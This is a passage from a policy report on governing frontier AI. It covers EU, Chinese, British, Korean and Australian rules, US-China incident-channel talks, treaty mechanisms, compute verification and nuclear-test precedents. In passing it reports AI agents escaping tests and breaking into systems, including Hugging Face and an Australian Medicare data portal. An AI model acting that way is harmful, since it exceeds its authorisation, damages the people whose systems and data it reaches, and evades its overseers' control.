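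The omnibus also shows how fast the EU can revise a statute. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Legislators faced a deadline because rules for high-risk uses of AI would have begun on 2 August and the technical standards for them were late. They postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, left the duties on general-purpose models in place, and banned apps that create sexual images of real people without consent.

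### Waiting for a permanent standard

Under the Act, developers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which officials must overcome if they think the company has broken the law. Signing the code does not give a company this presumption.

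The standards for high-risk uses give some idea of how long this takes. The Commission formally requested them in May 2023. In October 2025 two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). A standard gains legal effect only if the Commission, after reviewing it, lists it in the EU's official journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

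By early 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as the high-risk standards, the standard would arrive in mid-2030. The code could therefore stay in use through several generations of the models it covers. That may be an advantage, because the Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, and a standard would be harder to change.

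A standard would also move the drafting into private organisations, where companies supply many of the experts and outsiders see less of the work than they did with the code, whose drafts were published. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

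### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had a year to comply before anyone could punish them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

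OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack twelve days before these powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, and also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office has few people to build on these early steps. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began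 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget.

When the European Commission is discussing a serious risk with the developer of a frontier model, the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding by decision, much faster than any legislature could pass a law. The omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power over chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Office can also inspect the company's premises in the EU, and must publish its decisions. Breaking a binding commitment can lead to a fine. In June the US Commerce Department also obtained commitments from Anthropic within weeks, but through a private letter of doubtful legality.

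### China's interim measures

In China, "interim measures" is a common title for a binding regulation. Ministries and agencies issue measures to carry out existing laws, and they tend to add the word "interim" when the subject is new and they expect to revise the text. The measures rank below laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, and below the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. They usually have no expiry date, and "interim" can stay in a title for decades. China collected value-added tax under the State Council's "interim regulations" from 1994 until a statute replaced them on 1 January 2026.

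The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft Interim Measures for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Public comment changed the rules a good deal. The draft required everything a model generated to be true and accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version calls for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and leaves most penalties to existing laws. It also exempts AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

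Any service that could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its model and training data against a national checklist.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with accounts that officials can use to try the model.
3. The provincial office does its own checks and passes the application to Beijing.
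4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it lists the service and the company can launch it. A company that builds on a model already on the list only has to register locally.

Officials can withhold acceptance of a filing, so the system works much like licensing, though "filing" sounds like simple notification. The CAC had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. No US agency has comparable authority to approve models before release.

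The checklist mostly tests a model's answers. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The rules concentrate on political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A model with dangerous hacking skills might pass if it answered these questions properly. The rules also don't cover a model that the company keeps in-house.

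Parts of this system have already become more permanent. The checklist began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard in November 2025. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, adding its first general provision on AI. The provision supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules, risk assessment and safety supervision, but sets no specific duties for frontier developers. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, the higher maximum made them stricter without changing their text.

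A comprehensive AI law has made less progress. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan omitted it and referred only to legislation for AI's healthy development. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang said the work would begin by summing up China's experience of governing AI, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which could cover the development work that the Interim Measures exempt.

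The planning agency can't pass the law itself, and Wang gave no date. The justice minister had already said in March that the government would speed up research on AI legislation in 2026. For now, the 2023 interim measures are still the main rules for generative AI, and regulators have kept using interim measures for new subjects. In December 2025 the CAC published a draft set for chatbots that imitate human personalities.

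### Britain, South Korea and Australia

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within months of deciding it needed one, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, far more than the EU's evaluation unit. But it has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, so it can test only what companies agree to share. When members of Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, they had to write an open letter, because there was no British law to enforce.

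Britain's Labour government promised legislation for the most powerful models in July 2024. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the legislation would make companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. More than two years after the first promise, Britain still has no such law. The government has a large majority in the House of Commons, so a hostile legislature doesn't explain the delay.

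South Korea has an AI law but has delayed fines under it. Its National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, with only one vote against. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and set up a system for handling safety incidents. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so a frontier company would care more about an order to correct a violation or about the embarrassment.

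The grace period lets companies ask questions and officials adjust the detailed rules before either side has much at stake. The EU had a similar period between August 2025 and August 2026, but with much larger fines possible afterward.

In September 2024 the Australian government published ten voluntary guardrails, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and proposed making nearly the same list mandatory for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. In December 2025 it shelved the mandatory rules and chose to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. Six months later an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

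Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government was planning tougher rules, but these were still plans in early December. A duty to report incidents would be the most obvious place to start. Australia's privacy law generally requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, so it may not have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. The government could reuse some of the 2024 proposal's drafting, though that proposal focused mainly on AI products that Australians use rather than agents that escape from tests abroad.

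### Whether executive-led systems codify faster

A government that doesn't have to bargain with an independent legislature seems likely to turn interim rules into law sooner. The table measures time from the first public draft or proposal, except for South Korea, where the count starts with the Assembly that passed the law.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Legal force | How officials can change it |
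|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 years 3 months, plus 2 years before fines for frontier developers | Statute | New EU legislation, which took 8 months in 2025–26 |
| EU code of practice | About 9 months | Voluntary, but supports duties in the Act | New draft, then another assessment by the Commission |
| China's Interim Measures | 4 months | Binding regulation | The agencies can amend it themselves |
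| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About 20 months, plus at least a year before fines | Statute | Amendment by the Assembly, or by decree for details |
| British testing institute | Months | None over companies | Ministers can change its role |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Shelved after 15 months | None | – |

China was clearly the fastest to impose binding rules on companies, but unlike the EU and South Korea, it has no AI statute. Its legislature can act quickly. The Standing Committee first considered the Cybersecurity Law amendments in September 2025 and passed them about seven weeks later, so China could probably have had an AI law by now if its leaders had wanted one enough.

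China may lack a broad AI law partly because the interim rules already work for the government. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market without a new law. Similarly, emergency declarations let the US Congress put off replacing its lapsed export-control law. Chinese leaders may also worry that a broad law would slow companies competing with American ones. A Chinese AI law would still matter because it could set heavier penalties and settle which agency is in charge.

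Britain is further evidence against the claim, because its government controls the legislative timetable and has the votes but has left its safeguards voluntary. In the United States, the reporting duty President Biden imposed by executive order ended when his successor revoked the order. China's measures have lasted more than three years under the same leadership. Executive rules seem to last mainly where the executive doesn't change, which would make them unreliable in a democracy.

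The EU and South Korea also both had AI bills under discussion before ChatGPT appeared, so their legislatures could add rules for powerful models to those bills. That may have mattered more than how much power the executive had. This is only a plausible guess, because there are so few countries to compare, but it suggests that a government with no bill ready should start drafting one before the next serious incident.

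The EU's combination of a statute and a code is the easiest binding system to update without losing the underlying duty. The code can change as testing improves, and companies that dislike the new version still have to obey the Act. China's agencies can revise their measures even faster, but companies and the public have less say in the result and less chance to challenge it in court. But the rules in both systems apply mainly to models that reach the public, and it is uncertain how far either system could control a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

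## From first contacts between states to a binding agreement

A US law can stop an American company from training a dangerous model, and Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but neither government can bind the other's companies. Binding companies in both countries would require an agreement, and the two governments have barely started on one. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

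### What the United States and China agreed

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue them regularly. Two years later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry placed that month's AI discussion under the existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so AI could become part of the bargaining over tariffs.

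Each government published its own account after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's text still uses the term AI.

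Neither government promised to slow anything down, and they left the channel mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel was still in development and gave no start date (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

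Chinese negotiators seem to want more detail. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the talks who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report one.

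These details matter because a government under attack may have only hours to work out who is responsible. If a swarm of Chinese AI agents broke into American power companies, officials in Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A prompt warning would help if the other side believed it, but a government could also send a false warning as cover for a real attack.

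Each government can share through the channel only what it knows. OpenAI was slow to discover the attack on Hugging Face, and no federal law required it to tell the government afterwards. The United States would therefore need a domestic incident-reporting law before it could reliably warn China.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. A week later, an essay in Caixin described the exchange as planned for that month, and there is no clear public record of a meeting since. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the US could argue that this satisfied its looser wording. But a talk between leaders is a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how to test models.

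In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the two leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved before a major military operation. That would go further than President Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

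The governments also disagree about where any agreement should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the US dialogue alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). While he is president, a narrow agreement between the two countries is much more likely than a worldwide treaty. The leaders have another chance to discuss one in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

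### From parallel restraint to ratification

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the main rules for how states make and leave treaties. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that even the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain bound both countries. Two separate government statements, such as those of September, are almost certainly not binding.

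States can commit themselves in several ways short of a ratified treaty:

| Step | Legal force between the states | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel restraint: each state limits its own companies | Usually none | Changes its own rules |
| Political declaration | None | Stops following it |
| Executive agreement | Binding once in force | Follows the exit clause; a US president can usually do this alone |
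| Signed treaty, not yet ratified | A duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose | Makes clear that it will not join |
| Provisional application | Binding for the parts the states agree to apply | Notifies the others that it will not join |
| Ratified treaty | Fully binding | Follows the exit clause, often with 3 to 12 months' notice |

The steps are roughly in order of increasing political effort, but their legal force doesn't rise steadily. For example, an executive agreement, which a US president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, binds the country more tightly than a treaty the president has only signed. "Executive agreement" is a category of American law, and China considers the same document a treaty.

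Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty. If a treaty would ban training runs above a certain size, a signatory that rushed to finish a huge run before the treaty took effect might breach Article 18, because the knowledge of how to build the model could not be taken back. A signatory that kept buying chips probably would not be in breach. A state can also end the duty easily. In 2000 the United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and in 2002 the Bush administration ended the country's Article 18 duty with a short letter.

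Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force if the treaty allows this or they agree to it some other way. Unless they decide otherwise, a state can stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Treaty obligations can bind a state even when it applies them only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2009 it gave notice that it would not join, but that came too late to affect the case brought by shareholders of Yukos, an oil company Russia had dismantled. In 2014 arbitrators relied on the treaty when they ordered Russia to pay the shareholders about $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025.

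Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally can't withdraw from a ratified treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even when withdrawal is allowed, a state must give at least twelve months' notice, which is a long time in AI development. Anyone drafting an AI treaty should therefore write the exit rules deliberately.

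### The provisional life of the GATT

The best-known provisional treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments cut tariffs on one another's goods. Twenty-three countries negotiated it in Geneva from April to October 1947. They meant it as a stopgap until a larger body, the International Trade Organization, took over.

Waiting for every parliament would have taken too long, so eight governments, including the United States and Britain, signed a short Protocol of Provisional Application. It worked as follows:

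1. From 1 January 1948 they applied the tariff cuts and the rule that a cut for one member went to all.
2. They applied most of the other trade rules "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". A government could therefore keep an old law that broke those rules.
3. A government could leave on 60 days' notice, compared with six months under the GATT itself.
4. The GATT would enter into force definitively once governments with 85% of the members' trade had accepted it. Almost none ever did.

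The planned organisation never came into being. President Truman gave up trying to get it through Congress in 1950, and the stopgap stayed in place. More countries joined, and members negotiated successive rounds of tariff cuts. By the end of 1994 it had 128 members. The World Trade Organization replaced the provisional arrangement on 1 January 1995, after 47 years.

The exception for old laws also lasted. Until 1979 the United States charged extra duties on many subsidised imports without first showing, as the GATT required, that they had harmed an American industry. It kept another old law that protected its printers by restricting imports of certain American books. Congress had set that law to expire in July 1982 but extended it over President Reagan's veto. In 1984 a GATT panel found that the exception no longer covered the law because the United States had set an end date and couldn't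 go back on it, which meant that other countries could enforce a sunset clause in a domestic law.

The GATT started quickly enough to be a useful model for AI. The first tariff cuts came less than nine months after the Geneva talks opened, though the talks followed more than a year of preparation, including a conference in London that produced a full draft.

Suppose the United States and China signed a cap on training runs and applied it provisionally on the GATT's terms. Chinese agencies could probably enforce the cap through new interim measures. The US government has no clear power to stop a training run, so it would owe China little more than reports until Congress acted. China would be unlikely to accept that for long, and could withdraw by written notice.

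GATT members could also easily tell when someone was cheating, because an exporter who paid too high a tariff had the receipt and a strong reason to complain. When a company trains a forbidden model inside its own data centre, no foreign business gets a bill that would reveal the violation and give it a reason to complain.

### What a US president can agree to alone

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 senators are there. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Presidents therefore make most international agreements in other ways.

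Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 and the World Trade Organization in 1994. This takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, which is easier than getting the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs.

Approving the agreement by ordinary law would also let Congress give inspectors their powers and set penalties in the same law. A treaty that limited what private companies may train would probably need a separate act of Congress to do this, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically become law that US courts can enforce.

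A president can also conclude an agreement on executive authority alone. That would probably be enough for the incident channel, since officials already have the power to talk to foreign governments and share what they know. A short executive agreement could settle which incidents to report, within how many hours, and whom to contact. Congress would not vote on the agreement, but the State Department would have to send Congress the text. Since 2023 the department has also had to report significant non-binding deals to Congress.

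A president would find it much harder to agree to limits on development without Congress, because of a clause in the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. No official may "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. It is unclear whether the clause covers a training cap on civilian companies. A chatbot is not an armament, but officials on both sides treat frontier models as military assets, and a cap that exempted the armed forces' own models would be worth little to China. A president who agreed to a cap alone would face a serious objection, though it might be hard to find anyone with standing to sue.

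The clause applies only to obligations, so a president can still make a political declaration, which probably explains part of the appeal of such declarations. The agreement Bessent described on human involvement in military operations doesn't need anyone's consent in Washington, but the next president could ignore it.

Winning 67 Senate votes might not make an agreement last much longer. Presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without asking the Senate, and courts have declined to stop them. Congress can try to prevent this. In a 2023 defence act, it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law, and it could put the same condition in a law approving an AI agreement. China's procedure has fewer obstacles. The Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies and ends important treaties, and it rarely goes against the leadership.

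### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has already written a legally binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and, under President Biden, the United States. The treaty enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. That had not happened by late 2025.

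The Convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. Governments must assess risks, keep people informed and offer remedies to people harmed by AI. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but each government decides for itself whether to impose one.

The Convention would do very little about frontier development. National defence falls outside its scope, governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. That exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, so the Convention might have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though lawyers could have disputed this. The Convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. Governments report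 to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. China took no part in the negotiations.

Its negotiators got countries with very different legal systems to agree by keeping the duties broad and letting each state decide how to meet them. A treaty that limited training could not leave its terms that open, because each side would want to know exactly what the other had given up.

### Drafts for a stricter agreement

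*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, 2025) is the most detailed of the stricter proposals. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22, but let people keep using today's models. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold.

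The draft would also require states to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so this threshold leaves a fairly wide margin. That margin is needed because better methods let companies do more with the same compute. For the same reason, the draft would ban some research outright, and inspectors would interview researchers to check that they had stopped.

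Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a looser Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could go above a compute threshold but would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

| | Council of Europe convention | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Superintelligence agreement |
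|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Each government's own judgement | A finding of unacceptable risk by safety institutes | Nothing further; the limits apply from the start |
| Limit on development | None | Audits above a compute threshold | Ban above 10^24 operations, and on some research |
| Verification | Reports by governments | Audits under the institutes' oversight | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, intelligence |
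| Exit | About three months' notice | Left for negotiators to settle | A year's notice, with continuing checks |

The conditional treaty requires less of companies while their models look safe, so it should be easier to sign. But it postpones the hardest decision. The Chinese and American institutes would have to agree that a particular model was too dangerous just when its owner had the most to gain from continuing. If each institute judged only its own country's companies, the treaty would do little to build trust, but the Senate would probably reject a treaty that let a foreign institute halt an American company.

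The superintelligence agreement avoids that argument because a number of operations is easier to check than a level of risk. Its drawbacks are a very low limit and an exit rule that few great powers would accept. A state that wanted to leave would have to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, and if it tried, they could take protective action, including force in the extreme case. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

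The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* also relies on an agreement between states, which it calls Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used the same label in October 2025 for a strong international deal that removes most of the pressure to race and allows perhaps ten years for safety work. That period would include at least two US presidential elections, and any winner could withdraw from an executive agreement.

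### How each side could check the other

Dean and Larsen's system of job logs and auditors relies on courts and whistleblowers to keep a company honest. In an agreement between states, the government itself may cheat, and it can jail an employee who reports it or order a company to falsify logs.

Foreign intelligence services can find some training sites without the host country's permission. Suppose a training run must finish in 90 days on H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips and roughly 45 megawatts, which requires a large building, heavy cooling equipment and a grid connection. Satellites can find a site like that. A run of 10^24 operations would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. States could therefore rely partly on satellites to verify a high limit on training compute,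 but a limit as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would require them to keep track of the chips themselves.

Satellites also can't tell what the chips in a known data centre are doing, since serving customers and training a model look much alike from above. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model:

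1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The company keeps a record of every large training run, with enough detail to repeat parts of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their snapshots match a run the company declared. They repeat some steps to confirm that the record is genuine.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

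If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But they could check every chip on the list and still miss a secret data centre, so the scheme depends on tracking chips. The United States has sales records for Nvidia's chips, though smugglers have moved many of them since. It knows much less about the chips that China makes, and would need access to Chinese factories to track them. China would ask for the same access to the factories that supply the United States, most of which are in Taiwan.

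*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six fairly independent layers of checks. Some are built into the chips, some are in devices attached to them, and some rely on people, such as rewards for whistleblowers. An adversary would have to defeat several layers at once. However, engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of this equipment. Each side would also worry that the other was using inspectors or monitoring devices to steal its models.

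Verification is therefore not ready for a strict treaty, and it would be a mistake to sign one on the assumption that it soon will be. Governments could still check a high cap on training reasonably well, at least for the largest sites. A ban on particular kinds of research would be far harder to check, because a few people with a modest number of chips could break it.

### Which step should come first

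Amodei would start with companies, then bring in democracies, and then try to reach an agreement with China. Embedded evaluators could learn how to inspect a frontier company in places where employees can speak to journalists and judges can order the release of documents. American and British inspectors would also find it easier to trust each other's results. Negotiators would then have methods to offer China that had already been tested.

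But much of what makes those inspections work would be missing in China. Beijing has no reason to accept evaluators who answer to American companies or their allies, and it might see a club of democracies that also restricts its access to chips as an attempt at containment. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Amodei's sequence also leaves China free to continue in the meantime, so it suits short delays like his 60–90-day wait much better than long ones.

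The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause at once and negotiate during the pause. A full pause is the easiest limit to inspect, and it would show China that the offer was serious. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, so the talks would have about that long. The GATT's negotiators took less than nine months, but they started from a draft and dealt with tariffs that anyone could look up, whereas the September statements don't use a common name for the technology.

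The other side also has to be able to verify a pause. China could see that American companies had stopped releasing models, but not whether they had stopped training them. Unless Washington let Chinese or neutral inspectors into American data centres, Beijing would have to take its word, and might reasonably keep training its own models. The United States would then have used up its lead and got nothing in return.

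States can instead begin with restraints that benefit each of them whatever its rival does. A government that makes its companies protect model weights from thieves is better off even if the other government does nothing. The same goes for keeping AI agents off the open internet during tests. Nobody needs to verify such measures, because neither side gains by cheating.

How far this can go depends on how a government weighs two risks. Suppose it puts the harm from a catastrophe caused by its own companies at 100 units, and the harm from losing its technological lead at 20. A three-month wait for outside testing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, which reduces expected harm by 3 units. If the wait also raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 percentage points, it adds 2 units of expected harm, and the government should wait even if its rival doesn't. If the chance rises by 20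 points instead, the wait adds 4 units, and the government would want proof that its rival was waiting too.

A state would probably adopt most security measures and short testing periods on its own, but it would accept a year-long cap on capabilities research only by treaty. People who think AI is likely to escape control would support more unilateral measures than people who mainly fear China, which explains much of the disagreement about the order of steps. New evidence about the danger could therefore make a state willing to do alone what it would once have done only by treaty.

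A government would like to hear about the other side's AI incidents and keep its own quiet. But the victims of an escaped agent usually have records of the intrusion, so a government that hides an incident runs a fair risk of being caught. That makes incident reporting a better subject for a first binding agreement than a limit on training.

A sequence built around verification would begin with security measures that each country adopts for itself and an executive agreement that sets a definition and a deadline for the incident channel. Meanwhile, American companies and inspectors from allied countries could develop ways to check training, as Amodei wants. Before a cap on the largest runs is needed, negotiators should draft it with a clause for provisional application, and Congress should pass the powers to enforce it. The AI Futures Project's pause would have a much better chance if the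 draft, inspectors and legal powers were ready when it began. Without them, the two governments would spend most of the year arguing over definitions.

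## What earlier moratoria and interim agreements became

Governments and scientists have often halted or capped a dangerous activity in the hope that a lasting rule would follow. Five cases can help in thinking about AI: nuclear tests, long-range missiles, genetic engineering, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some of these stopgaps led to binding law, while others lapsed or lasted for decades without becoming law.

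### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and radioactive fallout got into milk. All three stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government announced its own halt without signing an agreement, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

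The main obstacle to a treaty was how to check compliance. In August 1958 experts from both sides had agreed on a design for a network of about 180 monitoring posts. A few months later American scientists reported that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The governments never built the network, and each watched the others with its own instruments.

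The moratorium held for two years and ten months. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It exploded dozens more in the next two months, including the largest in history, so it must have been preparing for some time. The US Air Force had disbanded its atmospheric test unit two weeks before the announcement. The United States carried out a small underground test in September but could not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

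A pause in AI training could end the same way. A company or country that kept its data, code and staff ready for a huge training run would gain the most by breaking the pause, and its rivals might not learn of the preparations until the run was over.

The next steps followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct line between them, the "hotline", which used teleprinters rather than telephones. It was working ten weeks later. The memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route but not which events either side had to report. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have not yet made a comparable agreement for their AI incident channel.

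Negotiators secured a nuclear test ban by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to check. The Soviet Union would accept at most three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. After nearly five years of talks, negotiators finished it in Moscow in less than two weeks. It needed only three ratifications and took effect on 10 October 1963. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

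The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) points out that all the nuclear powers kept testing underground. The United States carried out most of its tests after 1963. An AI treaty that covered only training runs large enough for satellites to find might have a similar result, because developers would put more effort into methods that need less computing power.

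### The test moratorium that never became law between states

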